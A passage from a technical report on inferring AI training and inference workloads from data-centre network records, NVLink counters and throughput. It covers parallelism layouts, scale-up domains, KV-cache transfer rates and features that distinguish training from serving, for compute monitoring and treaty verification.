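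If a group of experts spans several servers, the all-to-all flows will appear in switch records, and LLMPrism will misclassify them because it has labels only for pipeline traffic and gradient exchanges. Flows of one fixed size, as in the benchmark, would look like pipeline traffic. In a real model, the number of tokens sent to each expert varies, so the flows would have many sizes and look like gradient exchanges. An analyst would need a third label for all-to-all traffic, and could try to identify it by looking for a return exchange that mirrors the outward one.

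Raffi and colleagues also give cases in which gradients come in only one size. For an image model trained with data parallelism alone, their benchmark divides the gradients into 50 equal portions of 25.3 MB. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with both data and pipeline parallelism, it combines them in all-reduces of about 2 GB. If a customer's program did the same and the flow sizes reflected it, LLMPrism would label every gradient pair as pipeline. The connectivity check couldn't help, because there would be no correctly labelled pairs to build a chain from.

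The benchmark's sizes come from a simplified account of training, so they don't show how common this problem is. Jiang and colleagues' score of 96% before correction suggests that it was rare in their five jobs. Timing might help correct it, because in a job that uses both methods, pipeline transfers continue through most of the step, while gradient exchanges concentrate near its end.

### Inferring the layout without endpoints

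Liu and colleagues use even less information about each transfer. Their system, SkeletonHunter, looks for network failures on Alibaba's cloud for containerised training, which has more than 40,000 GPUs. To test the right connections, it has to identify which network cards communicate during a job. The operator cannot see how customers have divided their models, and the team ruled out modifying the network software in customers' containers on privacy, security and stability grounds.

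SkeletonHunter uses each network card's average throughput, recorded once a second, and doesn't need the source or destination of individual flows. It also doesn't have to find the jobs, because the cloud's control system lists each job's containers and cards.

The method depends on the similarity between copies of a model. Each copy does the same work, so cards in corresponding positions should have the same rhythm of busy and quiet periods. SkeletonHunter uses a short-time Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a signal repeats at different frequencies and how this changes over time. A clustering algorithm then groups cards with similar results, subject to three constraints:

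- The groups should be as close to equal in size as possible.
- The average group size, rounded to a whole number, must divide the total number of cards exactly.
- No group may contain two cards from the same server.

The group size gives the number of copies, d. Dividing the total number of cards by d gives t × p, the product of the tensor and pipeline degrees. SkeletonHunter tells pipeline stages apart by comparing the timing of their bursts, since the same burst appears at successive stages with a delay.

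A correct analysis of the Llama run would find 128 groups of 128 cards, but one-second samples would provide only about six readings per step. If the pipeline had not used interleaving, neighbouring stages would have finished their backward passes only about 0.13 seconds apart, so their order might have been hard to recover. The method is better suited to Alibaba's typical 30-second steps.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a 512-GPU job that uses eight-way tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. Before SkeletonHunter infers the layout, it has 64 possible destinations to test for each card, although the card communicates with only nine.

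Liu and colleagues evaluated SkeletonHunter on more than two million jobs over six months. They measured how well it found network failures and did not report a separate accuracy for the inferred groups. Of the failures it reported, 98.2% were real, and it found 99.3% of all known failures. Serious grouping errors would have left some active connections untested, so the high detection rate is indirect evidence that the groups were usually right. This evidence is incomplete because the researchers learned of missed failures from users' feedback.

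Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can fail when a customer starts a group of containers only to debug a model or communication library, or uses a new form of parallelism. SkeletonHunter, like LLMPrism, is built on the assumption that the traffic comes from training. A classifier would have to test that assumption. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether the inferred layout continues to fit later traffic, which might help.

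The way a network routes data affects where an operator should collect records. Some newer networks use packet spraying, which divides each flow among many paths to balance the load. In *FlowPulse*, Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues (2025) simulate such a network with 32 leaf switches, which connect to the servers, and 16 spine switches, which connect the leaves. When all the links work, each spine carries about one-sixteenth of a transfer between leaves. An analyst with records from only one spine would badly underestimate the size of every flow. Leaf switches are better places to measure flow size because they carry the whole transfer.

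Spraying preserves the repetition between steps. Krebs and colleagues show that each link from a spine to a leaf should carry nearly the same volume in every gradient exchange, as long as the set of broken links doesn't change. FlowPulse detects new faults by looking for departures from this volume. However, it could not find steps in ordinary switch records, because it depends on a modified communication library that tags each gradient packet with its training step number. FlowPulse also gives these packets priority over other traffic, which would otherwise disturb the pattern.

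### Systems that need software inside the job

Other monitoring systems avoid most of this guesswork by placing software inside the job. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *Mycroft* by modifying NCCL, the Nvidia library that many training programs use for collective communication. Its traces include each operation's name, position in the sequence, message size, time and group of chips, so an analyst would not have to guess from flow sizes whether a transfer belonged to an all-reduce. ByteDance has used Mycroft since October 2024 to find faults in training jobs.

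*EROICA* (2025) describes a way to measure step times without modifying the communication library. The training program loads EROICA, which adds timers to two functions in PyTorch, a common framework for building models. One function fetches the next batch of data and the other updates the weights. EROICA identifies the sequence of calls that makes up a step and records how long each repetition takes. If 200 calls pass without a match, it identifies the sequence again. The customer doesn't have to rewrite the program, but EROICA has to run inside it.

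Pulse, a 2026 system, comes closer to working from outside. Chen, Chien and colleagues (2026) write in *Seeing is believing* that it infers the type of parallelism by measuring traffic at a data processing unit, a programmable network device attached to a server. They also say that Pulse still replaces parts of NCCL to mark the start and end of operations, although their comparison table lists it as deployable from the host alone.

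Chen and colleagues argue that cloud operators can't rely on any method that changes software inside the customer's environment. Even a customer who rents a whole server typically gets a virtual machine or container that the operator can't look into, and they consider it unreasonable to require every customer to use an image supplied by the operator. The argument supports their own host-based monitoring system, but the same obstacle led Liu and colleagues to infer traffic patterns from throughput. Workload classification adds a problem of trust, because a customer who wanted to conceal a training run could remove or alter a tracing library, whereas flow records come from switches that the operator controls.

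## Allowing for traffic that never leaves a server or rack

By the earlier estimate, 90 to 95% of the data that chips exchanged in the Llama 3.1 405B run was tensor-parallel traffic that stayed inside Meta's servers, but the switches still carried the gradients. Newer hardware connects far more chips by fast links, so gradients may now bypass the switches too.

Developers keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up domain because the links there are much faster. *InfinitePOD* (Shou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the bandwidth of a data-centre network at about 200 to 800 gigabits per second, compared with terabits per second inside a domain. According to *Rail-only*, an H100 can send 3.6 terabits (450 GB) per second to other chips in its server, while Meta's network connections carried 50 GB per second. At full speed, the 237 GB of tensor-parallel traffic that each Llama chip sent per step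 would take about half a second over NVLink and 4.7 seconds over the network. A chip usually needs the result of one exchange before it can start the next block, so using the network could have lengthened the 6.2-second step by about two-thirds.

### Estimates of the hidden share

Most published figures for the share of traffic that stays inside a server or rack are calculated. In 2023, *Rail-only* analysed four GPT-style models of 146 billion to 1 trillion parameters on up to 384 eight-chip servers. For the largest model, pairs of chips in the same server exchanged about 300 GB per step, while pairs communicating between servers exchanged about 6 GB. *UB-Mesh* (2025), a proposal for a data-centre network, analysed an in-house mixture-of-experts model called MoE-2T. Tensor parallelism and sequence parallelism, which splits a sequence's tokens among chips, produced about 97% of its traffic.

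*Understanding Intra-Node Communication in HPC Systems and Datacenters* (Tarraga-Moreno, Escudero-Sahuquillo and colleagues, 2025) simulates networks of 256 and 1,024 chips, with eight chips to a server. It assumes that 80% of traffic stays inside the server for jobs that rely heavily on tensor parallelism, 85 or 90% for mixtures, and over 95% for pipeline parallelism alone. Because these percentages are assumptions, they don't independently confirm the other estimates. They also conflict with the Llama calculation, in which tensor parallelism accounts for nearly all the traffic inside the server and pipeline transfers cross the network.

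The simulation did show that heavy traffic inside a server can delay data arriving from other servers. A flow's recorded duration may therefore depend on traffic that the switch never carried. Byte counts are a safer basis than duration for estimating a job's size.

Larger domains reduce the visible gradient traffic too. *Rail-only* also modelled the trillion-parameter job on 4,096 H100s in domains of 256. Each group of chips that shared gradients had 64 members, 32 in each of two domains. The chips used a hierarchical all-reduce, which works in three stages:

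1. Chips in the same domain add up their gradients, leaving each chip with the sum for a different part.
2. Each chip exchanges only its own part with the matching chips in other domains.
3. Chips in each domain share the finished parts among themselves.

Suppose a group has x chips in each of y domains, and each chip starts with D bytes of gradients. Over the whole operation, each chip sends

2D × (x − 1)/x bytes inside its domain, and

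2D × (y − 1)/(xy) bytes outside it.

With x = 32 and y = 2, about 98% of the gradient traffic stays inside, which matches the share in *Rail-only*.

If the Llama run had used racks of 64 connected chips, with each rack holding one pipeline stage for eight copies of the model, a gradient group would have had eight chips in each of 16 racks. By the same formula, each chip would have sent about 1.5 GB of gradients through the switches per step, instead of 12.6 GB. An analyst who mistook this for the whole exchange would have underestimated the model's size by a factor of about eight.

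The developer could instead have put eight pipeline stages of a single copy in each rack. All the gradients would then have crossed the switched network, but without interleaving, traffic between pipeline stages would have crossed it at only one of the 15 stage boundaries. The layout therefore determines which of the two signals an operator sees. A method such as LLMPrism, which merges clusters of chips by server, would also have to merge them by rack.

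### From eight chips to thousands

In Nvidia's DGX A100 and H100 systems, the scale-up domain was a server of eight chips. The later NVL72 design extended it to a rack of 72 chips. Nvidia lists 20.7 TB of high-bandwidth memory for the current version, Vera Rubin NVL72. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Enters Full Production* (2026) reported in June that Nvidia planned to launch it in the third quarter and increase volumes by the fourth.

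AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* describes similar domains built from 64 or 144 of Amazon's own Trainium3 chips, in which switches let every chip communicate with every other. The larger version has 20.7 TB of memory, the same as Nvidia's rack, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). The next generation, Trainium4, will connect up to 1,152 chips and is due in the second half of 2027, according to 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026).

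Google reached much larger domains years earlier by a different method. Its TPU chips connect directly to their neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, and optical switches join blocks of 64 chips into larger systems. Shou and colleagues give maximum sizes of 4,096 chips for TPUv4 and 8,960 for TPUv5p. Google Cloud has since announced TPU 8t, a training system with 9,600 chips and two petabytes of memory. In *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, heise online expected systems of this generation to be operational later in 2026.

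Huawei has announced a system of comparable size, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 Ascend chips. At full size it fills 128 computing cabinets and 32 communication cabinets and has more than a petabyte of memory, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported in September that Ascend 950 systems had entered commercial use. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reported that Huawei Cloud began renting them to customers in China in September and abroad on November 30.

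Customers may not get the maximum size. The configuration in *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) had 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets. The product name could refer to either size, so an operator needs to know the size of the domain it installed.

Larger domains also encourage developers to split models differently. Shou and colleagues simulated training Llama 3.1 405B with no limit on the size of a tensor-parallel group. The best group size rose from 16 on 1,024 chips to 64 on 131,072. On 16,384 chips it was 32, with 16 pipeline stages and 32 copies of the model. Simulated utilization in that case was 37.6%, versus 25.8% when tensor parallelism was limited to eight chips. Meta achieved 41% on the same number of chips with that eight-chip limit, so the simulation probably exaggerates the benefit.

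If a developer adopted the 32-chip layout and kept Meta's batch size, each chip would send 3.1 GB of gradients per step, about a quarter of the original. Tensor-parallel traffic would rise from 237 GB to about 1,050 GB. More than 96% of the traffic would stay inside the domain, even if every chip sent full copies of its pipeline messages.

A mixture-of-experts model may not produce the all-to-all exchanges described earlier, because its developer can split every expert across chips (tensor parallelism) instead of placing whole experts on different chips (expert parallelism). Shou and colleagues simulated both choices for a 1.1-trillion-parameter model. When tokens were spread evenly, expert parallelism reached 31.5% utilization, slightly better than tensor parallelism's 31.2%, but it fell to 28.8% when the experts' loads were 30% out of balance.

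### Jobs that fit inside one domain

Memory is the first limit on what a domain can train. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for the optimizer's more precise copy of the weight and two running statistics. This is eight times the size of the weights alone, within the range of four to ten that Avesani and colleagues give. Training also needs memory for intermediate results.

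At 16 bytes per parameter, a 405-billion-parameter model needs about 6.5 TB of memory. That requires at least 11 servers with eight H100s each, but less than a third of the memory in a Vera Rubin rack. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.1 TB, which is too much for one H100 server but only about 5% of the rack's memory.

| Domain | Chips | Memory | Parameters that fit at 16 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
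| H100 server | 8 | 0.64 TB | 40 billion |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 20.7 TB | 1.3 trillion |
| AWS Trainium3, larger version | 144 | 20.7 TB | 1.3 trillion |
| Huawei Atlas 950, full size | 8,192 | over 1 PB | over 60 trillion |
| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | 2 PB | 125 trillion |

The last column gives upper limits because it sets aside no memory for intermediate results. The limits would be higher for a method such as LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

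The second limit is speed. Nvidia gives a peak of 160 exaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic for 40,000 Rubin chips, which works out to 0.288 exaFLOPS (2.88 × 10^17 FLOP per second) for a rack of 72. At Meta's utilization of 41%, one rack would take about 2.7 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia lists a training peak of 1.26 exaFLOPS per rack in 8-bit arithmetic, which would shorten this to a little over seven months at the same utilization.

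Fine-tuning is much quicker. Training all the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Using 16-bit arithmetic, the same rack could complete this in about six hours. The chips would exchange gradients at every step, but none of that traffic would cross the scale-out fabric.

The largest domains could also contain a pretraining run that passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Google advertises 121 exaFLOPS of 4-bit arithmetic for TPU 8t, and Techzine gives 8 exaFLOPS for the full Huawei system. Developers often train at higher precision, which is slower. If a job achieves only 20% of these peaks, the Google system would reach the EU's threshold in about five days and California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 48 days. The Huawei system would take 72 days to reach the EU's threshold.

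An operator therefore has to count the domains a job occupies before interpreting a lack of gradient traffic. If a job occupies several domains, a lack of gradient traffic between them is evidence against conventional training. If it occupies only one, the lack is almost no evidence either way, although the job may still read training data and write checkpoints over the frontend network.

### Counters inside the domain

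Within the domain, Nvidia's driver software can report how many bytes a chip has sent and received over NVLink, and NVLink switches keep similar counts for each port. The fabric manager, a program that sets up the switches, logs how it configured the links and which ones failed. This log can help show which chips were able to communicate, but it doesn't list individual transfers.

Access to these records depends on who controls the machine. A customer who rents a bare machine installs the operating system and the driver, so the operator normally cannot read the chips' counters directly.

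| Record | What it gives | Who normally controls it on a rented bare machine |
|---|---|---|
| Flow record from the scale-out fabric | endpoints, time, size and duration of each transfer | operator |
| Per-chip link counter | running total of bytes on the chip's links | customer |
| NVLink switch counter | running total of bytes at each port | customer in an eight-chip server; possibly the operator in a rack |
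| Fabric manager log | link configuration and faults | customer in an eight-chip server; possibly the operator in a rack |

Servers and racks differ because an eight-chip server contains its NVLink switches, and the fabric manager usually runs on that server. In a 72-chip rack, the switches sit in separate trays with their own management software, so an operator can keep control of the trays while the customer controls the servers. Companies such as Google and AWS, which design the chips and links and also run the cloud service, are better placed to collect such records than a provider that rents out whole Nvidia machines, but they may restrict their own access. According to *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026), the system that manages AWS's rented machines prevents even Amazon employees from reaching customers' data. A count of bytes reveals much less than the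 data itself, but the operator would still have to design its monitoring around such restrictions.

Even with access, an analyst can't treat these running totals as flow records. During the Llama run, tensor parallelism alone would have raised each chip's NVLink counters by about 2.3 TB per minute, but many different patterns of exchange could produce that total.

Taking several readings per step could reveal the 6.2-second cycle, but separating one tensor-parallel exchange from the next would require more than a thousand readings per second, because a 470 MB exchange takes only about a millisecond at full NVLink speed. If the gradients also stayed inside the domain, they would add only about 5 to 8% to the total, so an analyst would have a better chance of detecting them from a change in the traffic pattern near the end of each step than from the volume. Heavy NVLink traffic alone does not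 indicate training, since inference services also use tensor parallelism.

The layout of the links also affects the counts. In Google's grid, data for a distant chip passes through other chips, so a link's total can include traffic that neither of its two chips sent or needed. In a rack, several jobs may share the same switches. Shou and colleagues point out that when the size of a tensor-parallel group doesn't divide the number of working chips evenly, some chips are left over. A 72-chip rack can hold four groups of 16, leaving eight chips that the operator might assign to another customer. The analyst would then need a list of which chip uses each port to separate the two jobs.

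A monitoring device between the chips could provide more detailed evidence without relying on the customer's software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes network taps that would intercept the data chips exchange and compare it with the work the customer declared. Some versions could fit existing hardware, but the strongest would require redesigned components next to the chips. Researchers have yet to work out how to build suitable taps, or how to prove from their data that a cluster ran only the declared workload. The paper warns that customers could probably evade such systems until researchers make substantial progress. Unlike flow records and counters, taps would read the contents of the traffic, so the operator would need a way to analyse it confidentially.

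## Telling inference from training on the network

Copies of a model that answer users' requests don't exchange gradients. They receive prompts and send answers as tokens, which take only a few bytes each. In the simplest case, then, traffic volume should be enough to tell inference from training.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that countries could verify a treaty on AI by capping the bandwidth between small groups of chips, so that each group could serve a model but the groups could not train one together. To find a suitable cap, they compared how much data a group of 128 H100s would exchange with the outside during training and during inference. A group of that size held one copy of the model in the Llama 3.1 405B training run.

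### Gradients compared with tokens

For training, Scher and Thiergart assume that each group sends its gradients to a central server, at two bytes per number, and receives the average back. In each direction, this takes

(405 × 10^9) × 2 bytes / 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 GB per second.

For inference, they start from Meta's report that 16 chips could process about 5,000 prompt tokens per second, which scales to 40,000 for 128 chips. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. The incoming prompts therefore take

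40,000 × 17/8 bytes ≈ 85 KB per second.

The gradients need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as the prompts. Answers need even less, about 17 KB per second, because the same 16 chips generate only about 1,000 tokens per second.

The gradient figure is probably too low. Real training runs rarely use a central server, and the earlier ring all-reduce estimates of 12.6 to 18.8 GB per chip per step total 260 to 390 GB per second across 128 chips.

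The token figure is less certain, and Scher and Thiergart call the scaling from 16 chips to 128 a major source of error. If the chips achieve the same 400 TFLOP/s in prefill as in training, then at two FLOP per parameter per token, 128 chips would process about 63,000 tokens per second, so 40,000 is plausible. Errors of this size hardly matter because the ratio is over a million.

Where the analyst draws the boundary matters much more. Even an ordinary copy of this model needs two eight-chip servers to hold its 16-bit weights. If pipeline parallelism joins them, the first server must send 16,384 numbers, or about 33 KB, to the second for every token. At 5,000 tokens per second, that traffic is 164 MB per second, compared with about 11 KB per second for the tokens themselves. An analyst who measured traffic between servers, instead of around the whole copy, would see a much smaller gap between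 training and inference.

The gap also shrinks if a training run puts different layers in different groups. Passing intermediate results forward and gradients back would take about 66 KB per token for Llama, roughly 31,000 times the size of the token. Compressing the gradients or exchanging them less often can narrow the gap too.

### Separate pools for prefill and decode

Many inference services now move much more than tokens between groups of chips. When the same chips handle both prefill and decoding, a long prompt can delay other users' answers. *Beyond the Buzz* (Mitra, Borkar and colleagues, 2025) examines an alternative in which one pool of chips does all the prefill and another does all the decoding. The operator can then choose the pool size, batch size and type of parallelism that suit each phase, but the KV cache for each prompt has to travel from the prefill pool to the decode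 pool.

Mitra and colleagues at Nvidia wrote in 2025 that few companies had adopted this method at scale. By April 2026, *Prefill-as-a-Service*, a paper from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, described it as the standard architecture for large-scale serving. Examples include Moonshot's Kimi chatbot and a deployment of DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100s, according to *ARK* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2026).

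Separate pools are most useful when prompts are much longer than answers. Nvidia recommends them when a prompt has more than eight times as many tokens as its answer, according to *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026). The median ratio in the production requests the paper used was 69.7.

The size of the KV cache follows from the model's dimensions. Each layer stores two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value, which later tokens use to retrieve information from it. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the general formula, which for one token is

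2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

A KV head is one of the parallel sets of keys and values in a layer. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and eight KV heads, with 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, each token takes up

2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 ≈ 516,000 bytes.

Lin and colleagues give the same figure as 504 KB, using 1,024 bytes to the kilobyte. A token's share of the cache is therefore about 240,000 times the size of its 17-bit identifier.

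Suppose that all 128 chips in Scher and Thiergart's group do prefill, and that the decode pool is in another group. The prefill group now sends out

40,000 × 516,000 bytes ≈ 21 GB per second.

The ratio of gradient traffic to inference traffic falls from 1.5 million to about 6, or to between 13 and 19 with the higher estimates for gradients. Scher and Thiergart's suggested cap of 125 KB per second would rule out serving Llama with the two pools in separate groups. If one group contained both pools, only tokens would cross its boundary, but the switches between its servers would still carry the caches.

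Two common practices change the 21 GB figure. Storing the cache at one byte per number would halve it, while reusing old caches can increase it. A service may keep the cache for text it has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation, and compute only the new tokens. *SmartGen* (2026) cites services with long prompts that found 60 to 90% of the tokens they needed in a stored cache. If the decode chip doesn't already hold the stored part, the service has to send it along with the new part. At 75%, it would send the cache for three old tokens with each new one, and the traffic would rise to about 83 GB per second. At 90%, the traffic would reach 206 GB per second, more than Scher and Thiergart's estimate for gradients. Both figures assume that the chips still process 40,000 new tokens per second, although long conversations would slow them down.

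A decode group can receive more data than a prefill group of the same size sends. At Meta's rate, 128 chips generate 8,000 tokens per second. If the ratio of prompt length to answer length is 8, the group receives caches for 64,000 prompt tokens every second, or about 33 GB. If the ratio is 69.7, it would receive about 288 GB per second and would need about 14 prefill groups to supply it. At that rate, traffic volume would no longer distinguish the decode group from a group in training.

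### Reported rates of KV-cache transfer

*Prefill-as-a-Service* gives rates for several newer models, calculated by timing prefill on servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips and dividing the cache size by the time taken. These rates show how fast a server produces data to send, but they were not measured at a switch. The table scales the rates for 32,000-token prompts to 128 chips.

| Model | Parameters | Rate per eight chips | Rate for 128 chips, calculated |
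|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 229 billion | 60 Gbps | 120 GB/s |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 33 Gbps | 67 GB/s |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 8.3 Gbps | 17 GB/s |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 309 billion | 4.7 Gbps | 9 GB/s |
| Ring-2.5-1T | 1 trillion | 2.6 Gbps | 5 GB/s |

The highest rate is close to Scher and Thiergart's 131 GB per second for Llama's gradients, and the lowest is about a twenty-fifth of that. The last three models produce less data because most of their layers limit how much they store for earlier text, so the cache grows more slowly with the prompt. The largest model in the table has the lowest rate, so an analyst can't estimate a model's size from its KV traffic, though gradient traffic sometimes allows this.

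The rate also depends on prompt length. For MiniMax-M2.5, it was 4.9 Gbps with 1,000-token prompts, rose to 60 Gbps at 32,000 tokens, and fell to 48 Gbps at 128,000. Mitra and colleagues say the rate falls for long prompts because prefill time grows faster than prompt length, while the cache grows only in proportion to it. Customers who switched from short questions to long documents could therefore increase a service's traffic about twelvefold, even if the model and chips stayed the same.

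*An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Yoon and Yu, 2026) examines one application with separate pools in a production trace from Alibaba. For each hour of one week, it compares the average time spent transferring caches with the average time spent on prefill. The median ratio was 1.10, so in a typical hour the transfers took slightly longer than the computation that produced the caches.

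This is good evidence that cache transfer can be a large part of a real service's work, but it comes from one application and measures time instead of bytes. A slow or congested network would make the transfers take longer without increasing the amount of data, so the ratio of 1.10 can't replace the estimate of 21 GB per second.

Yoon and Yu also modelled coding agents, which repeatedly add a short result to a long conversation. In their simulated service, the median conversation that moved to a new decode chip required each H100 in the prefill pool to send 28.6 GB per second, but only while prefill was running. A chip in the Llama training run would have averaged 2.2 to 4.4 GB per second over its network port. The agent figure is so high because prefill takes only a fraction of a second when nearly all of the conversation is already in the cache.

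Services differ in how often they move conversations between chips. Mooncake, the system behind Kimi, sends the full cache at every turn to whichever decode chips are least busy. In Yoon and Yu's model, a service that tries to keep each conversation on the same chips would resend the old cache for only 7.6% of turns. Two services with the same users and the same AI model could therefore produce very different amounts of traffic.

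A very large transfer, or "elephant flow", is not enough to identify training, because a single transfer during inference can be as large. Lin and colleagues calculate that the cache for a 100,000-token prompt to Llama 3.1 405B is 48 GB, which would fill a 400-gigabit connection for 960 milliseconds. If eight chips each sent a different eighth of the cache, each would send about 6 GB, almost the same as the 6.3 GB of gradients that each chip held in the training run.

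### Exchanges among decode chips

Mixture-of-experts models add traffic within the decode pool. In the usual arrangement for decoding, described in *InfiniLoRA* (2026), each chip handles attention for some of the requests and sends their tokens to the chips that hold the right experts. To generate tokens, a chip has to read the weights of every active expert it holds. Spreading the experts over more chips gives each chip less to read and can leave more memory for KV caches, as *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) explains. Prefill often works better with smaller groups of chips, because spreading the experts widely can make the load less even.

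Suppose a model has 60 expert layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and eight experts for each token. If all the experts are on other chips, sending a token out and back at two bytes per number takes

60 × 8 × 8,192 × 2 × 2 ≈ 15.7 MB.

If 128 chips together generate 8,000 tokens per second, each chip sends about 1 GB per second. Gradient traffic in the Llama run averaged 2 to 3 GB per second per chip, so the volumes are again similar.

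Inference and training differ in the size of individual transfers. If each user receives 40 tokens per second, the chips run a forward pass every 25 milliseconds, with 120 exchanges in each pass. A chip sends about 200 KB in one exchange, compared with 8 MB for each all-to-all exchange in Raffi and colleagues' training benchmark. A busier service would process more tokens at once and send larger messages, which would reduce the difference.

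Bonato and colleagues traced both training and inference and found a similar contrast. The inference traces, from DeepSeek and Llama models, had shorter bursts and smaller messages than the training traces. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on eight chips, changing network bandwidth had little effect on the calculated running time. These traces recorded collective operations, so they don't show how much KV-cache transfer would add in a service with separate pools.

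Some of this traffic may never reach a switch in the scale-out fabric. Mitra and colleagues' simulations of DeepSeek-R1 consistently favoured keeping expert parallelism within a group of chips joined by NVLink. In a 72-chip rack, that could hide all exchanges between experts while leaving the KV transfers visible.

Developers can divide the work further by putting attention on one group of chips and the feed-forward blocks on another. Intermediate results then cross between the groups at every layer. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026), which simulates several such designs, describes these transfers as smaller and more frequent than those of the KV cache. To someone monitoring the network, they would look somewhat like the pipeline traffic of a training run.

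### Features that still differ

Since volume is unreliable, an analyst needs to look at the timing, direction and order of transfers. Five differences remain useful. Researchers have measured most of them in training, but the corresponding claims about inference rest mainly on how the services work.

| Feature of training | Evidence from training | Evidence from inference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | measured in production jobs | irregular cache transfers inferred from the design |
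| Whole-group synchrony | observed in a production run | lack of synchrony between copies inferred |
| Two-way symmetry | calculated, with measured exceptions | one-way cache transfers inferred from the design |
| Little dependence on user demand | daily variation of 1 to 2% measured | changes in demand reported, effect on traffic mostly inferred |
| Exchanges repeated in the backward pass | measured in a small model | absence inferred, since there is no backward pass |

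LLMPrism's timing method relies on training steps repeating at a fixed period. *NetKV* (Ojewale, 2026) argues that KV transfers during inference are fundamentally different because they start when requests arrive and vary in size with the prompt. This description of the mechanism is convincing, but the paper's experiments use a simulator to test a method for choosing decode chips, and do not test whether an observer could recognise the pattern.

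Decoding also has a regular cycle, with one forward pass per token. At 40 tokens per second per user, the cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, compared with 6.2 seconds for a Llama training step. In Ojewale's model, the decode cycle lengthens as more requests share a chip, so its length should change as users come and go.

Cycle length is less helpful for small training jobs. In Bonato and colleagues' model, a training step for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 16 chips takes about 0.84 seconds. An analyst should therefore also check whether the cycle length stays constant for hours. Even this check could fail if a customer ran inference on a large set of documents in batches of equal size.

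Chips that share the experts of one model have to exchange data during inference too. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) evaluates a system in which the same group of chips takes part in every exchange, and each chip pads its messages to match the busiest chip's. In a switch's records, this could look like a regular collective exchange among equal partners, much like training.

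Training and inference differ in whether separate copies of the model wait for each other. In training, one slow server can hold up every copy, as *From Detection to Recovery* describes. If one copy in an inference service slows down, the others can continue. An analyst could look for such a slowdown and check whether the whole job pauses. This test won't help with a job that has only one copy of the model.

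**Two-way symmetry.** In training, each chip sends about as much as it receives in both ring all-reduces and pipeline transfers. In inference, KV caches go only from prefill chips to decode chips, so a prefill chip should send far more than it receives, and a decode chip should receive far more than it sends. Pipeline traffic in inference also travels mainly in one direction.

This is one of the easiest features to test because the test needs only separate counts of bytes in and bytes out. A counter that combines the two directions, like the one behind Konishi and colleagues' port measurements, would hide it. The measurement period also matters because operators can reassign chips between the pools. Mitra and colleagues found that the best ratio of prefill to decode chips could fall from 3.5 to 0.5 as the required response time shortened. If a chip did prefill in the morning and decoding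 in the afternoon, its totals for the day could look balanced.

A strong imbalance between data sent and received is good evidence of inference with separate pools. Balanced traffic is weak evidence of training, because expert parallelism produces it in inference too, with experts returning roughly as much data as they receive.

The pattern of connections can strengthen the test. A training chip normally exchanges data with the same few chips for the whole job, while a prefill chip may send caches to many different decode chips. In the Alibaba trace, the least busy set of decode chips in a group changed from one five-minute period to the next 42% of the time. A service that chose destinations by load would therefore change them often, although Yoon and Yu did not report the flows.

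**Dependence on user demand.** A training run can work at the same rate all day. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that throughput in Meta's Llama training run varied by only 1 to 2% with the time of day, and attributes the variation to the effect of higher midday temperatures on the chips' clock speeds. Inference for chatbots should vary more, since people send more requests at some hours than at others. *Prefill-as-a-Service* describes slow, often periodic changes in demand, with short bursts on top.

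If traffic among the chips regularly rises after incoming requests increase, the job is probably inference. An analyst could look for this pattern by comparing two networks in servers like those Yoon and Yu describe, where requests and answers travel on the frontend network and KV caches travel on the faster backend network. The requests may be hard to pick out, however, because the prompts for 128 chips, at 85 KB per second, would share the frontend network with much larger transfers to and from storage.

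A steady load doesn't rule out inference. *Shift Parallelism* (2025) reports that production services receive both interactive requests, which arrive one or a few at a time, and batch jobs with thousands to millions of requests at once. A large batch job or generating rollouts for reinforcement learning could keep the chips busy around the clock for days.

Inference has no backward pass, so no gradients return along the pipeline, and each expert layer needs only two all-to-all exchanges, compared with at least four in training. Training's backward pass also goes through the layers in reverse order, whereas inference always runs from the first layer to the last.

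*Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* measured the four exchanges in a small model, but finding them in switch records would be harder. An analyst would have to separate each layer's exchanges from the next layer's and match each backward exchange to its forward counterpart. Differences in volume between pairs of chips could allow this matching, unless every chip pads its messages to the same size. Inference also produces one matching pair of exchanges, as tokens go to the experts and return, so a single pair is not evidence of a backward pass.

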